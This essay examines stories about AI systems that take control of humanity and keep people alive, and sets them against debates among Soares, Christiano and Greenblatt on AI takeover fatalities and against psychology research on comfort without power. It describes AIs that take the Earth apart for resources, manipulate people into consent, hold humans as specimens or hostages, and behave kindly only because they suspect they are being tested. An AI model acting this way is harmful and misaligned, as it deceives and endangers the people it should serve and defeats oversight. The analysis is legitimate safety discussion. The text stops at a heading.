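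Eventually the machine releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, and humans no longer appear in the game. The screen stops showing money and customers and starts showing how much of the Earth's matter is left to use. No scene shows anyone dying, and a player busy with the next upgrade can easily miss that anything has happened to people. Lantz didn't need to give the machine a personality, because the player supplies the motive, and many players will click for hours to watch a number rise. But even this game has enemies. In its last part, self-copying probes spread through space, and the player has to fight the ones that drift away from the goal.

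"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), published under the name Iceman, is fan fiction based on the *My Little Pony* cartoons. A games company builds CelestAI, a machine that talks a great deal, to run an online pony game, with the goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI finds that it can do this best by copying human minds into its simulated world. Its designer has made it ask for consent first, so it persuades people to come. Once it has everyone it can get, it takes the Earth apart to build more computers, and it later treats alien life that doesn't fit its definition of a human as raw material.

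CelestAI's goal includes satisfying people, so it isn't strictly an indifferent optimizer, but it disregards everything else, including whether somebody would prefer a good life without ponies. The plot depends on the rule about consent, which gives the human characters something to decide. They can learn little from CelestAI's warm manner, because warmth is also an effective way to get consent. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the ways the future could go wrong, describes the suspicion that everything a resident interacts with is CelestAI in disguise, and that the resident has become "a hungry ghost" in its terrarium. The essay says this suspicion is probably right.

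Neither work shows people living under a wholly indifferent keeper. The paperclip machine keeps nobody, and CelestAI keeps people because its goal mentions them. Lantz and Iceman may have been realistic about this, because a wholly indifferent machine would probably not keep anyone.

### Why indifference would probably be fatal

Soares argued in a 2023 LessWrong post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI indifferent to people would kill everyone. He was answering people who thought such an AI would have no reason to go out of its way to kill them. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

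One of Soares's reasons is energy. He recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth's surface releases about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. Although that is little compared with the sun's whole output, Soares argues that a machine able to collect both would burn the forests as long as they held more energy than it took to collect them. The extra energy would let it spread sooner, and so reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

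The machine could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the sun with energy collectors or took the sun apart, the Earth would freeze.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill people than to watch them indefinitely while they tried to evade surveillance. He doesn't think trade would save them either, because he expects that a capable enough AI could turn their matter into better trading partners.

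Another commenter in the thread disputed the point about rivals, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each human would use little energy compared with what human bodies need anyway, because the guards would be copies of systems the AI already had. If that is right, an AI could hold people securely with almost no extra resources, and the argument depends on how much it would lose by leaving them the means to live.

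### The price of sparing people

In the same thread, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he put the chance at about 50 percent rather than 99. He also thought Soares had done a bad job of explaining why the chance wasn't 1 percent. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its available resources by killing everyone.

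In Christiano's account, the main drawback of sparing people is delay. An AI that built industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill a great many people as a side effect. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year. This is very little for a machine that plans to use the universe for billions of years. Over ten billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion. He calls the energy in living things a rounding error next to the delay. He also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

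Sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources that a very faint preference would decide whether it did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano says human societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, sparing people they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He could see the chance that an AI cares a little being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10. A faint preference that people should die would be just as decisive, and he allows that an AI might have one.

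These fractions would still provide a lot of energy. The Earth intercepts slightly less than half a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that set aside a billionth of the sun's output for people would give them more than twice the energy that now reaches the whole planet. Even a trillionth would be about twenty times what humanity currently uses.

Christiano didn't think total indifference was the most likely cause of death. He was more worried that AIs at war with one another couldn't risk a few days' delay to keep people alive, that a weak AI would kill people to make its takeover succeed, or that an AI would have some other preference, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

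Soares answered that he hadn't thought about the question much and had only meant to collect the basic points. He expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make long fights over resources unlikely. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he thinks it would replace them with an improved copy, which he counts as killing them. He also accepted that people might get a small future on an asteroid converted into a computer, or in an alien zoo, and said he wasn't very confident in arguing against this. His post claimed only that an AI with no regard for people would kill them.

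Many of his critics accept that claim. One is Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks extinction is fairly unlikely even after a takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he says all humans would die if AIs held effectively all power, didn't care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. The two sides disagree about how often an AI would have no motive to keep people alive, and about what a weak motive would achieve.

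An agent with a faint preference won't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who much prefers coffee to tea orders coffee every time, rather than one tea for every hundred coffees. A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised this objection, and pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, which an AI could find many uses for. Greenblatt replied that he had in mind a kind of caring that doesn't shrink as the agent gets richer. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they liked having galaxies. Humans show that this kind of restraint is possible, but they are a single example, and nobody has shown that training would produce it in a superintelligence.

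### Estimates of who would survive

One commenter in the 2023 thread roughly estimated that, if a misaligned AI had already taken over, there was a 50 percent chance it would kill more than 99 percent of people, and that in two thirds of those cases it would kill everyone. The commenter later lowered the 50 percent to 20 and added a 40 percent chance that more than half of all people would die. These figures exclude cases where the AI lets everyone live out a normal lifespan but ends human civilization after that.

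Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research break the question into steps, though he describes them as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He gives about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a faint motive to keep people alive, either because they prefer it themselves or because somebody else might reward them for it. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a faint motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or was racing other AIs and couldn't accept the delay. The AI might also simply never act on the motive. He notes that people and organisations hardly ever pursue very minor aims that take very few resources, though an AI might be better at this.

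Multiplying these figures leaves about a 70 percent chance that a faint motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion wipes people out. AIs that actively want people dead, or changed beyond recognition, add about 4 percentage points, and killing during the takeover adds roughly 5. In total, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

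He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into very different people without their informed consent, but not if they agree to let a machine copy their minds and run the copies. CelestAI's residents might therefore be survivors by his definition, if their consent would hold up after they had thought it over.

Soares responded that any weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that a rogue superintelligence would at best reduce humanity to something like zoo animals. A reader who commented on the notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent. Most of the reader's estimate came from the possibility that an AI would keep people because aliens might value them.

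Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, recalled in 2026 that Greenblatt's notes had prompted a lot of interesting discussion. One estimate made in response to Greenblatt gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent of people, and a 29 percent chance that it either kills everyone or keeps a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, with no separate figure for the zoo-like outcome. Under the same estimate, the expected death toll if there is a takeover is about 89 percent of people.

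The numbers differ so much because they are guesses about minds nobody has built, and one disputed assumption can move the answer from 15 percent to 85 percent. They are also mostly estimates of how likely people are to die. Greenblatt's 75 percent chance that humanity survives includes outcomes where people live in sealed shelters, run as software or remain on an intact Earth, and he doesn't say how likely each is.

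### How the omission changes the odds

Stories that leave out indifferent machines leave out the ones with the least reason to keep people alive. Suppose a machine in control has a 40 percent chance of having strong feelings about people and a 60 percent chance of being wholly indifferent. Suppose also that machines with feelings keep people alive 90 percent of the time, and indifferent machines 5 percent of the time. The chance that people are kept alive is then 39 percent, with 36 points from the machines with feelings and 3 from the indifferent ones. Someone who knew only the machines with feelings, from novels and films, would estimate it at 90 percent.

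The invented figures are generous about how often machines with feelings would keep people. In the *Terminator* films, the machines try to exterminate people because they see them as a threat. If machines with feelings kept people only half the time, the filmgoer's estimate would be 50 percent, still more than twice the true figure of 23 percent.

The error would be much smaller if Christiano is right that few AIs would be wholly indifferent. With indifferent machines at 10 percent instead of 60, and the other figures at their original values, the true figure is about 82 percent, compared with the filmgoer's 90. The size of the error therefore depends on the question Christiano and Soares disagree about. It also depends on whether stories affect people's estimates at all, which no experiment has tested for this subject. At most, it follows that people who expect to be kept because of stories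 should lower that expectation.

In the first version of the example, only about one in thirteen of the worlds where people are kept has an indifferent keeper, so a person who had never heard of such keepers would be wrong about a small share of those worlds. But that share depends heavily on the assumption that indifferent machines keep people one time in twenty. If they had good practical reasons to keep people and did so 30 percent of the time, they would account for a third of the worlds where people are kept.

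Stories also leave out keepers with a real but very weak preference for human survival. The commenter who gave 10 to 15 percent describes one, using made-up values. This AI loses 1 unit if it kills a person, gains 10 if it lets people use a star, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. It would slow its expansion to avoid killing the eight billion people who exist, but it would never give them a star. They would receive only what they needed to stay alive and plausibly be happy. The keeper might hardly think about people once it had made these arrangements, but a novelist would be tempted to portray it as stingy or affectionate.

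### Custody without care

The commenter who disputed the cost of guards also pointed out that people might be worth keeping for science, for trade, or because the AI was unsure how other powerful beings would respond to human deaths. An AI could act on any of these reasons without caring how people felt. It would give them whatever comfort its purpose required.

Laboratory mice live under a similar arrangement. Staff control their temperature, food and exposure to infection, because a sick mouse can spoil the results, and they usually kill the mice when the experiment is over. A mouse that could reason might conclude from its clean bedding that the staff cared about it. Readers of fiction would be prone to the same mistake about an AI keeper, because machines that look after people in stories nearly always have feelings about them.

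Humans held as specimens would live in whatever conditions helped the keeper answer its questions. It might study them to learn how evolved minds work, perhaps to predict aliens it expected to meet. The keeper might leave some groups hungry or isolated to learn what hunger or isolation does, while a comparison group in the next valley lived in comfort. The hungry people might look for the reason in their own conduct, though their conduct had nothing to do with it. Once it had complete records, or scans of enough brains, the study would end and the keeper would have no further use for the living specimens.

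People kept as bargaining goods might not be awake. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save the states of human brains and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt estimates in the Redwood Research notes that keeping people only as software might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and preserving the Earth more again, though probably still under a billionth. An AI that planned to sell people would presumably keep them in whatever form used the fewest resources and was still acceptable to a buyer. Soares notes that the sale might happen billions of years later, and that buyers might run several copies of the same person or alter people before running them.

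Trade could also produce some of the best lives available under an indifferent keeper. If the buyers cared how people had lived before the trade, and could check, the keeper would have a reason to give people health, company and even freedom. How good those lives were would depend on what the buyers wanted and how much they could check. If they could confirm only that the people were undamaged, the keeper would have no reason to provide anything else.

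A keeper might also use people as hostages. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could kill or mistreat people to threaten somebody who cared about them. He thinks this is unlikely, but expects that it would lead to outcomes worse than death. The captives could suffer as badly as AM's, and begging would make no difference unless it affected whoever the keeper was threatening.

An AI would keep people as insurance only if it had doubts about its own situation. Christiano suggests that a surviving civilization might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and then offer resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI that thought it might be in such a test could decide that sparing people was worth the few resources it would take. Soares finds such arguments relatively implausible and calls them "galaxy-brained". If an AI did accept one, people's living conditions would depend on what it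 guessed the testers wanted. It might decide that bare survival was enough and keep people in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans outside, which Greenblatt considers compatible with a very weak motive to keep them alive. If it thought the testers valued happiness, it could treat people generously. If it became certain that nobody was testing it, it could stop providing for them.

People might also be useful as allies for a while. Greenblatt thinks an AI could plausibly gain by killing fewer people during a takeover, because it would keep the support of humans it still needed. Those humans might live very well, with good food, medicine and some influence over the AI's plans, for as long as there was work only they could do.

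## Do stories misjudge how provision without power would feel?

A keeper that no longer needed anybody's labour might still house, feed and heal people. Provision without power is a life in which a ruler meets people's material needs but they can neither influence the ruler nor leave. Novelists who imagine such a life usually make somebody in it miserable, and readers usually find the misery believable. Psychologists have studied real conditions that resemble parts of this life, as well as how accurately people predict their own feelings.

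### Six hundred years with nothing to do

The programmer Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. In it, a computer gains control over matter. Its designer, Lawrence, has given it rules borrowed from Asimov that require it to protect people from harm and otherwise do what they ask. It makes everyone immortal and grants almost any wish. Caroline, whom it saved on her deathbed, has lived like this for nearly six centuries. For sport, she arranges to die in painful ways, and the computer restores her each time. In his blurb for the book, Williams writes that she can have anything she wants "except the sense that her life has meaning".

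Lawrence mentions in passing that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death. These people stay in the background, as the Culture's contented citizens do, because a plot needs trouble. So even within the novel, Caroline's misery shows only that the arrangement doesn't suit everyone. Some of the other complaints deserve little sympathy, such as Fred's that he can't kill anybody. Williams uses Fred as an example in his commentary *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, where he explains that his characters are angry because they can no longer grow in directions that interest them.

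Williams also argues from real people. He thinks that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that people enjoy a task because completing it changes them. He sat in casinos with card counters who had mastered blackjack so completely that they could barely contain their boredom while tens of thousands of dollars an hour changed hands. He says that winning the first million was an adventure but the second was a grind. This is decent evidence that a mastered game becomes dull, but weaker evidence about a whole life, since the card counters could go home and do something else. Williams adds that power doesn't make people happy, and that this is why the rich are so often miserable. In surveys, though, richer people generally report somewhat more satisfaction.

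Caroline lacks a challenge, but she also can't take risks unless the computer allows them. It intervenes whenever a number it calculates falls below 1, and her dangerous contracts bring that number down to about 1.06. The number once fell to 0.99, after a contract without a time limit had left someone lost in endless artificial pleasure, and the computer has insisted on time limits since then. Caroline might be unhappy because she has everything, or because she needs permission for the one thing she cares about. Williams gave her both troubles, so we can't tell from her story which one makes her unhappy.

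### Two reasons why imagined comfort repels

George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943) in the left-wing weekly Tribune, argued that writers can describe happiness only by contrast with hardship. Dickens's Cratchit family enjoy their Christmas dinner convincingly because they usually don't have enough to eat. Orwell thought happiness fell flat without that contrast, and he found William Morris's utopians melancholy and Swift's virtuous horses dreary. He also thought hardly anyone would want to live in the heaven described by Christian writers, although they had made hell vivid. He compared people who invent utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

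On this view, people in each age imagine relief from their own troubles. Overworked people pictured heaven as endless rest. Medieval songs about spring sounded joyful because spring brought fresh meat and vegetables after months of salt pork. A modern reader who has plenty to eat gets no such relief from a story in which a machine serves dinner.

Bostrom offers another explanation in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). The book asks what people would live for if machines could do everything better. He says that our goals and our picture of ourselves depend on our present situation. People are trying to pay the rent, bring up children or get fit, and none of these projects would carry over to a radically different world, so thinking about life there feels like thinking about somebody else's. It is easy to want a single improvement,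 such as an end to childhood leukaemia in the present world. But after enough improvements the result stops being attractive, which he compares to too much plastic surgery.

Orwell and Bostrom both explain why comfort makes poor reading, but their explanations predict different things for the people living in it. Orwell wrote that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. If this is only a limit on description, people under a generous keeper could be very happy even if stories about them were poor reading. If feelings also depend on contrast, the first generation would be the happiest, because they would remember hunger and illness. Their grandchildren would feel little about food and medicine they had always had.

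Bostrom's explanation predicts the opposite order, with the first generation the most lost because they formed their goals in another world. A surgeon with twenty years of training would grieve for surgery when machines took it over. Her granddaughter would grow up with other ambitions and might miss surgery no more than most people today miss ploughing with oxen. Caroline belongs to the first generation, so her misery fits Bostrom's explanation better, but Williams could just as easily have written about a bored granddaughter.

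Bostrom considers that the granddaughter might not be fine. He compares the things people have to do to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, and asks whether people without it would turn into contented blobs. He thinks other things could replace necessity. People could set themselves goals with rules against shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They could also want things from one another that no machine can supply. His interviewer gives the example of a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was. Bostrom also suspects that "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or keeping up a tradition, would become noticeable once urgent needs had gone.

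Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds this exploration effective but unfinished. Bostrom suggests that beauty and pleasure might make up for a lack of meaning, but he never explains how to weigh them against meaning.

The interview also assumes that people still broadly control the AI, so golfers can decide which shortcuts to forbid. People under a keeper could do this only with its permission, which they could lose at any time, as Caroline nearly did. Bostrom's hopes therefore apply better to the provision in such a life than to the lack of power.

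### Unplugging from the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. They would believe, for example, that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse to use it, and many philosophers have taken this refusal as strong evidence that people want more than pleasant experiences. The machine's users have false experiences, whereas people under an AI keeper might live in an entirely real world. But researchers have used the thought experiment to test how people judge a comfortable, unfamiliar life from outside, much as readers of stories about keepers do.

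In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality, much as Nozick expected.

Felipe De Brigard had reversed the question in a 2010 study. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, and asked whether they would leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent wanted to leave when he said nothing about their real lives, so 46 percent would stay. When he told them that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent would stay, and when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent would. If the students had cared mainly about reality, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave for the life in Monaco.

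De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to remain as they are. Keeping one's present life means refusing the machine in Nozick's scenario but staying connected to it in De Brigard's. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he suggests that risk aversion may also influence the choice.

Only 24 students answered the prison version, and if the other groups were of similar size, one student accounts for the gap between 46 and 50 percent. Another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out that De Brigard's scenarios treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Someone who stays in the machine because a husband or a friend is in it isn't showing a bias toward the status quo. But when Smith ran his own version with a more varied sample from two countries, 71 percent stayed, compared with 59 percent in De Brigard's closest equivalent. Weijers concludes that the status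 quo still had a noticeable influence.

De Brigard's reversal is also biased, because it makes the machine the familiar option. Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed his time in the machine far more. Boris would forget making the choice, and the students were to ignore the effects on his family. About 55 percent said he should choose the machine.

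Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives weren't equally pleasant. Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be just as happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

| Scenario | Researcher | Chose the machine |
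|---|---|---|
| Leave reality for the machine | Weijers | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | De Brigard | 46% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | De Brigard | 87% |
| Already in the machine, real life rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Stranger used to both, machine more enjoyable | Weijers | 55% |
| Stranger used to both, equally happy in either | Rowland | 10% |

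Rowland's interpretation explains most of the results in the table: people value contact with reality for its own sake, but many will give it up for a much more enjoyable life. Horror at the tank probably affects their answers too. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less invasive offers and found that people were more willing to take, for example, a pill that produces the experiences.

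Weijers's surveys also differed in whether people in the machine had real power to choose. In an earlier version, they still made their own decisions, and 60 percent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, they only felt as if they did, and 55 percent chose it. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so the surveys give at most a hint that losing real choice put anybody off.

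### Judging a keeper from outside

Someone reading about an AI keeper compares an unfamiliar life with the one they have. If status quo bias affects this comparison, they will find the keeper more repellent than its faults justify. Weijers's earlier surveys roughly indicate the size of this effect. When Boris was offered a place in the experience machine, 48 percent of students thought he should take it. When he had already spent half his life there, 60 percent did. The 12-point difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the machine is hypothetical.

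The same bias would favour the keeper among people born under it. They might refuse to leave for a free but dangerous world, as De Brigard's students refused Monaco. Their reluctance to leave would not show which life was better, and neither would our reluctance to enter.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 as a check for status quo bias. Someone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad should ask whether a change in the other direction would be good. Suppose somebody objects to a keeper that halves the number of practical decisions people make. Would they like to make twice as many, and test their own drinking water or choose their own antibiotics? If not, they need a reason to think that today's number is about right. They may have one, since people have built their skills and friendships around present arrangements. But the test can't justify a keeper's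 decisive power. A person may be happy to let a utility company test the water because voters can replace its regulators.

### Predicting how it would feel

Psychologists call predictions of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. They have found that people making these predictions give too much weight to whatever the question brings to mind and underestimate how much they will get used to things.

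In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students in the American Midwest and Southern California. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California. A question about California makes people think about sunshine, which takes up little of a Californian's attention on a weekday. A story about a keeper likewise draws attention to the keeper on nearly every page, but a woman living under one might spend most of her morning thinking about her sore knee and an argument with her brother.

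In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert and colleagues (1998) studied how academics adapt to decisions about tenure, a permanent job. On a seven-point happiness scale, assistant professors expected people who got tenure to be about two and a half points happier over the next few years than people who didn't. Among academics who had already received their decisions, the difference was only about half a point. Those who were denied tenure had found other jobs or other reasons to be cheerful, which the assistant professors hadn't taken into account.

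Dialysis patients depend on a machine to stay alive, and many spend hours attached to it several times a week. Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 patients and 49 healthy people record their moods on handheld computers for a week. The researchers couldn't detect a difference in happiness between the groups, though healthy people expected the patients to be much less happy. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference. The comparison with an AI keeper is also limited, because patients know why they need the machine and it doesn't decide where they live or what they may read.

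Some of these errors may be smaller than they look. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers often ask people how they will feel about an event, then later ask how they feel in general, and treat the mismatch as a mistake. People also don't adapt to everything. Studies that follow workers for years have found that unemployment can lower satisfaction for a long time, and that some people don't fully recover even after finding another job. People might not simply get used to powerlessness either.

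### A plant to look after

The best-known evidence on this comes from a Connecticut nursing home, where Langer and Rodin (1976) tested the effect of small choices on residents of two floors. On one floor, an administrator told the 47 residents that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and decide which evening to watch a film. On the other floor, he told the 44 residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy. These residents also got plants, but the nurses chose and watered them, and the staff picked the film evening.

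Three weeks later, ratings by the residents themselves, nurses and an interviewer suggested that 93 percent of the first group had improved overall. Only 21 percent of the second group had improved, and most of the rest had declined. When Rodin and Langer (1977) returned eighteen months after the experiment, seven of the 47 residents with more responsibility (15 percent) had died, compared with 13 of the other 44 (30 percent).

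The difference in deaths made the study famous, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Rodin and Langer first reported a clearly significant difference, then published a correction the following year because they had miscalculated. In an ordinary comparison, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as seven deaths against thirteen about 9 percent of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5 percent. That calculation also treats the 91 residents as separate cases, but Langer and Rodin had assigned whole floors rather than individuals. People on one floor share nurses, neighbours and infections, so one outbreak of flu or one exceptionally good nurse could have caused the difference.

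The residents could choose a plant but had no more power over the home than before. If the effect is real, a keeper might likewise make people healthier and happier by offering small choices while making every important decision itself. Perhaps people would value such gestures, though readers of fiction tend to expect captives to see through them.

Giving people control and then withdrawing it could do harm, though. Richard Schulz had students visit nursing-home residents and let some residents choose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Those residents did better at first than residents who had random visits or none, and so did others who only knew the schedule in advance. After the visits stopped, both groups that had benefited declined sharply, and the others didn't. The experiment had only 40 residents, so this evidence is tentative. A keeper that gave people a say while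 it was useful and later took it back might leave them worse off than if they had never had it.

### Money without work

Unemployed people on benefits are partly provided for and often feel powerless, but their unhappiness has several possible causes. They may be short of money, or people who were already unhappy may be more likely to lose their jobs. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They randomly offered some refugees paid work and gave others the same money without work. A control group got neither.

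Work improved the refugees' psychological well-being substantially more than money alone did. Although they were very poor, 66 percent of those who had worked were willing to keep working temporarily without pay. These results are strong evidence that having something to do can matter to people apart from the income it brings.

The refugees also resemble a kept population more closely than most unemployed people do. Aid agencies supplied their basic needs, the authorities limited their movement and employment, and they had almost no influence over either. But they had fled mass violence, and their rations were far below what a rich keeper could supply. The experiment lasted weeks, whereas a keeper's rule might last for centuries. It also changed people's activity without changing who ran the camp, so it is better evidence about idleness than about power, and it only partly separates Caroline's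 two troubles.

Unlike the kept, the unemployed also live mostly among adults who have jobs. Using German survey data, Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they still had no job. Retirement freed them from the expectation that they should be working. If nobody under a keeper worked, people might feel more like pensioners than like the unemployed, at least in societies that no longer judged people by their jobs. The Rohingya evidence suggests that this wouldn't help everyone, because work improved people's lives in the camps even though joblessness was already common there.

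### Too gloomy or too comfortable

Stories probably make everyday life under a keeper seem gloomier than it would feel. Authors concentrate on the unhappiest residents, and readers compare the keeper with a life they already know. Neither has much reason to consider how people might get used to the arrangement. A person born under a generous keeper might be cheerful most of the time, and a novel about someone as unhappy as Caroline gives no good reason to doubt it.

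People who look forward to being kept can err in the other direction. Like Orwell's man with toothache, somebody with a dull job and a large mortgage will think about being rid of both, and may expect the relief to last. People can also focus on free food and medicine and overlook what is missing, just as those who imagine living in California focus on the sunshine and overlook the rest of life there. The experiment with the refugees suggests that people suffer from having nothing to do, even when someone else pays. The evidence that lack of control is harmful in itself is weaker, and none of it involves a ruler whom people could never remove.

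These errors concern how a life feels, not whether it is good. Most of Rowland's participants distinguished the two. They thought Boris should choose reality for his own sake, even though he would be exactly as happy in the machine and would never know the difference. Some philosophers also hold that being at a ruler's mercy wrongs people however kindly the ruler treats them, and surveys of happiness can't test that claim.

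Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* draws a similar distinction. A sufficiently advanced society could prevent boredom by adjusting people's brains until they felt delighted and found everything meaningful, but those feelings might be mistaken. Bostrom warns against dismissing such pleasure too quickly, and thinks its critics might change their minds if they tried it. But if a keeper controlled the pleasure, their change of mind would be weak evidence that the pleasure was good for them. A resident who said she was content might have a good life, or the keeper might have removed her ability to notice what was wrong with it.

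## When can a story about a keeper teach something true?

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", overprotective robots operate on the brain of an old man who has tried to stop them. He wakes up cheerful and no longer remembers why he opposed them. A reader can easily finish the story feeling wiser about the danger of too much protection, but it isn't obvious how anyone could learn from characters and events that Williamson made up.

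Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence rules out treating the operation as something that happened. But scientists and philosophers do reason from invented cases, which they call thought experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, few people object to using them to illustrate complicated ideas or to teach, but using them to investigate reality is controversial.

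### Do readers learn as much as they feel they do?

The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks readers are right when they say a novel has taught them something. In *The Laboratory of the Mind* she accepts that this is puzzling, because works of fiction aren't literally true and nobody offers them as true.

Elgin's solution is to compare stories with experiments. A laboratory scientist isolates one part of nature and holds the rest fixed, rather than copying nature. A thought experiment does the same in the imagination, and Elgin regards a novel as a longer and richer thought experiment. In *Understanding*, Elgin (1993) calls thought experiments "scientific fictions" and literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments".

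A tailor's swatch shows the colour and weave of a cloth, though it is too small to make a coat. Elgin calls this relation exemplification. The swatch has to match the cloth only in the features it is meant to display, and Elgin argues that a scientific model that is strictly false can still give insight for the same reason. If she is right, Williamson's story can show what unlimited protection involves even if a real AI keeper looks nothing like his small black robots. Briesen (2021) explains in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding* that her theory is about understanding, which she doesn't think has to consist entirely of truths.

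The philosopher Gregory Currie doubts that we learn as much from fiction as we feel we do. According to Peter Lamarque's review of Currie's *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), the book suggests that readers, who already pretend that the characters are real people, may also be pretending to learn about life. They slip in and out of this pretence without noticing. Lamarque isn't sure how firmly Currie believes this suggestion.

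Currie mainly demands evidence. He accepts that people can learn historical and geographical facts from a reliable author, but he finds little evidence for the grander benefits, such as wisdom or insight into other minds. In a passage that Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020) quotes in a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie complains of a double standard. People who say fiction does harm have to produce evidence, while some books that praise its improving powers don't even consider providing any.

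Currie also warns that novels give readers an "easily won certainty" about what characters think, which nobody has about real people. This is a serious problem for stories about keepers. Williamson can make his machines sincere, but a person living with such a machine could judge it only by its behaviour, and a machine with quite different aims might behave the same way.

Another worry is that novels are more complex than thought experiments. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) notes that the best thought experiments deal briefly with a single, precisely described problem. Novels have subplots, surprises and vivid characters, and people read them over days or weeks. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) uses this against Elgin's comparison, since novelists add the kind of detail that experimenters remove because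 it might disturb the result.

They support this with research on how people judge short moral cases. People's verdicts shift with the nationality of the victims, and with whether someone kills by pushing a person or by pulling a lever. Changes in wording affect even professional philosophers who know the cases well. A novel has far more room than a paragraph for irrelevant details that can sway readers' judgment.

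Knowing that a story is invented may not help readers resist its false claims. In one experiment, readers who thought a story was fiction were more likely to accept its false claim that mental illness is contagious than readers who thought it was fact. In another study, labelling the story as fact or fiction made very little difference. Currie and colleagues compare the two studies and treat the question as open.

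Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that Currie holds fiction to a standard that science doesn't meet. Scientists aim at bold, imaginative discoveries, which later discoveries may well replace. This is a good defence of stories as a source of ideas, but less help to someone who wants to rely on those ideas, because scientists also test theirs.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, would judge a story about a keeper by the argument it contains. He holds that thought experiments are "merely picturesque arguments" and that the picture adds nothing to their worth as evidence. If the argument is good, anyone could write it out without the picture.

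Tamar Gendler replies that the translation loses something. One of her examples is Galileo's case against the old view that heavier things fall faster. On that view, if a light stone is tied to a heavy one, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more, so it should fall faster. Norton can set this out as premises and a contradiction. Gendler points out that a stubborn opponent could then reject a premise, perhaps by saying that the speed of the fall depends on whether the tied stones count as one object or two. Someone who pictures the stones can see at once that a piece of string couldn't make that difference.

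Norton's test is the safer one to start with for stories about keepers, because it produces something other people can check. Gendler's point still applies afterwards, since a reader may need to picture a case to judge whether a premise is plausible. But intuitions about keepers deserve less trust than intuitions about stones, which everyone has handled, because nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

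### Possibilities and probabilities

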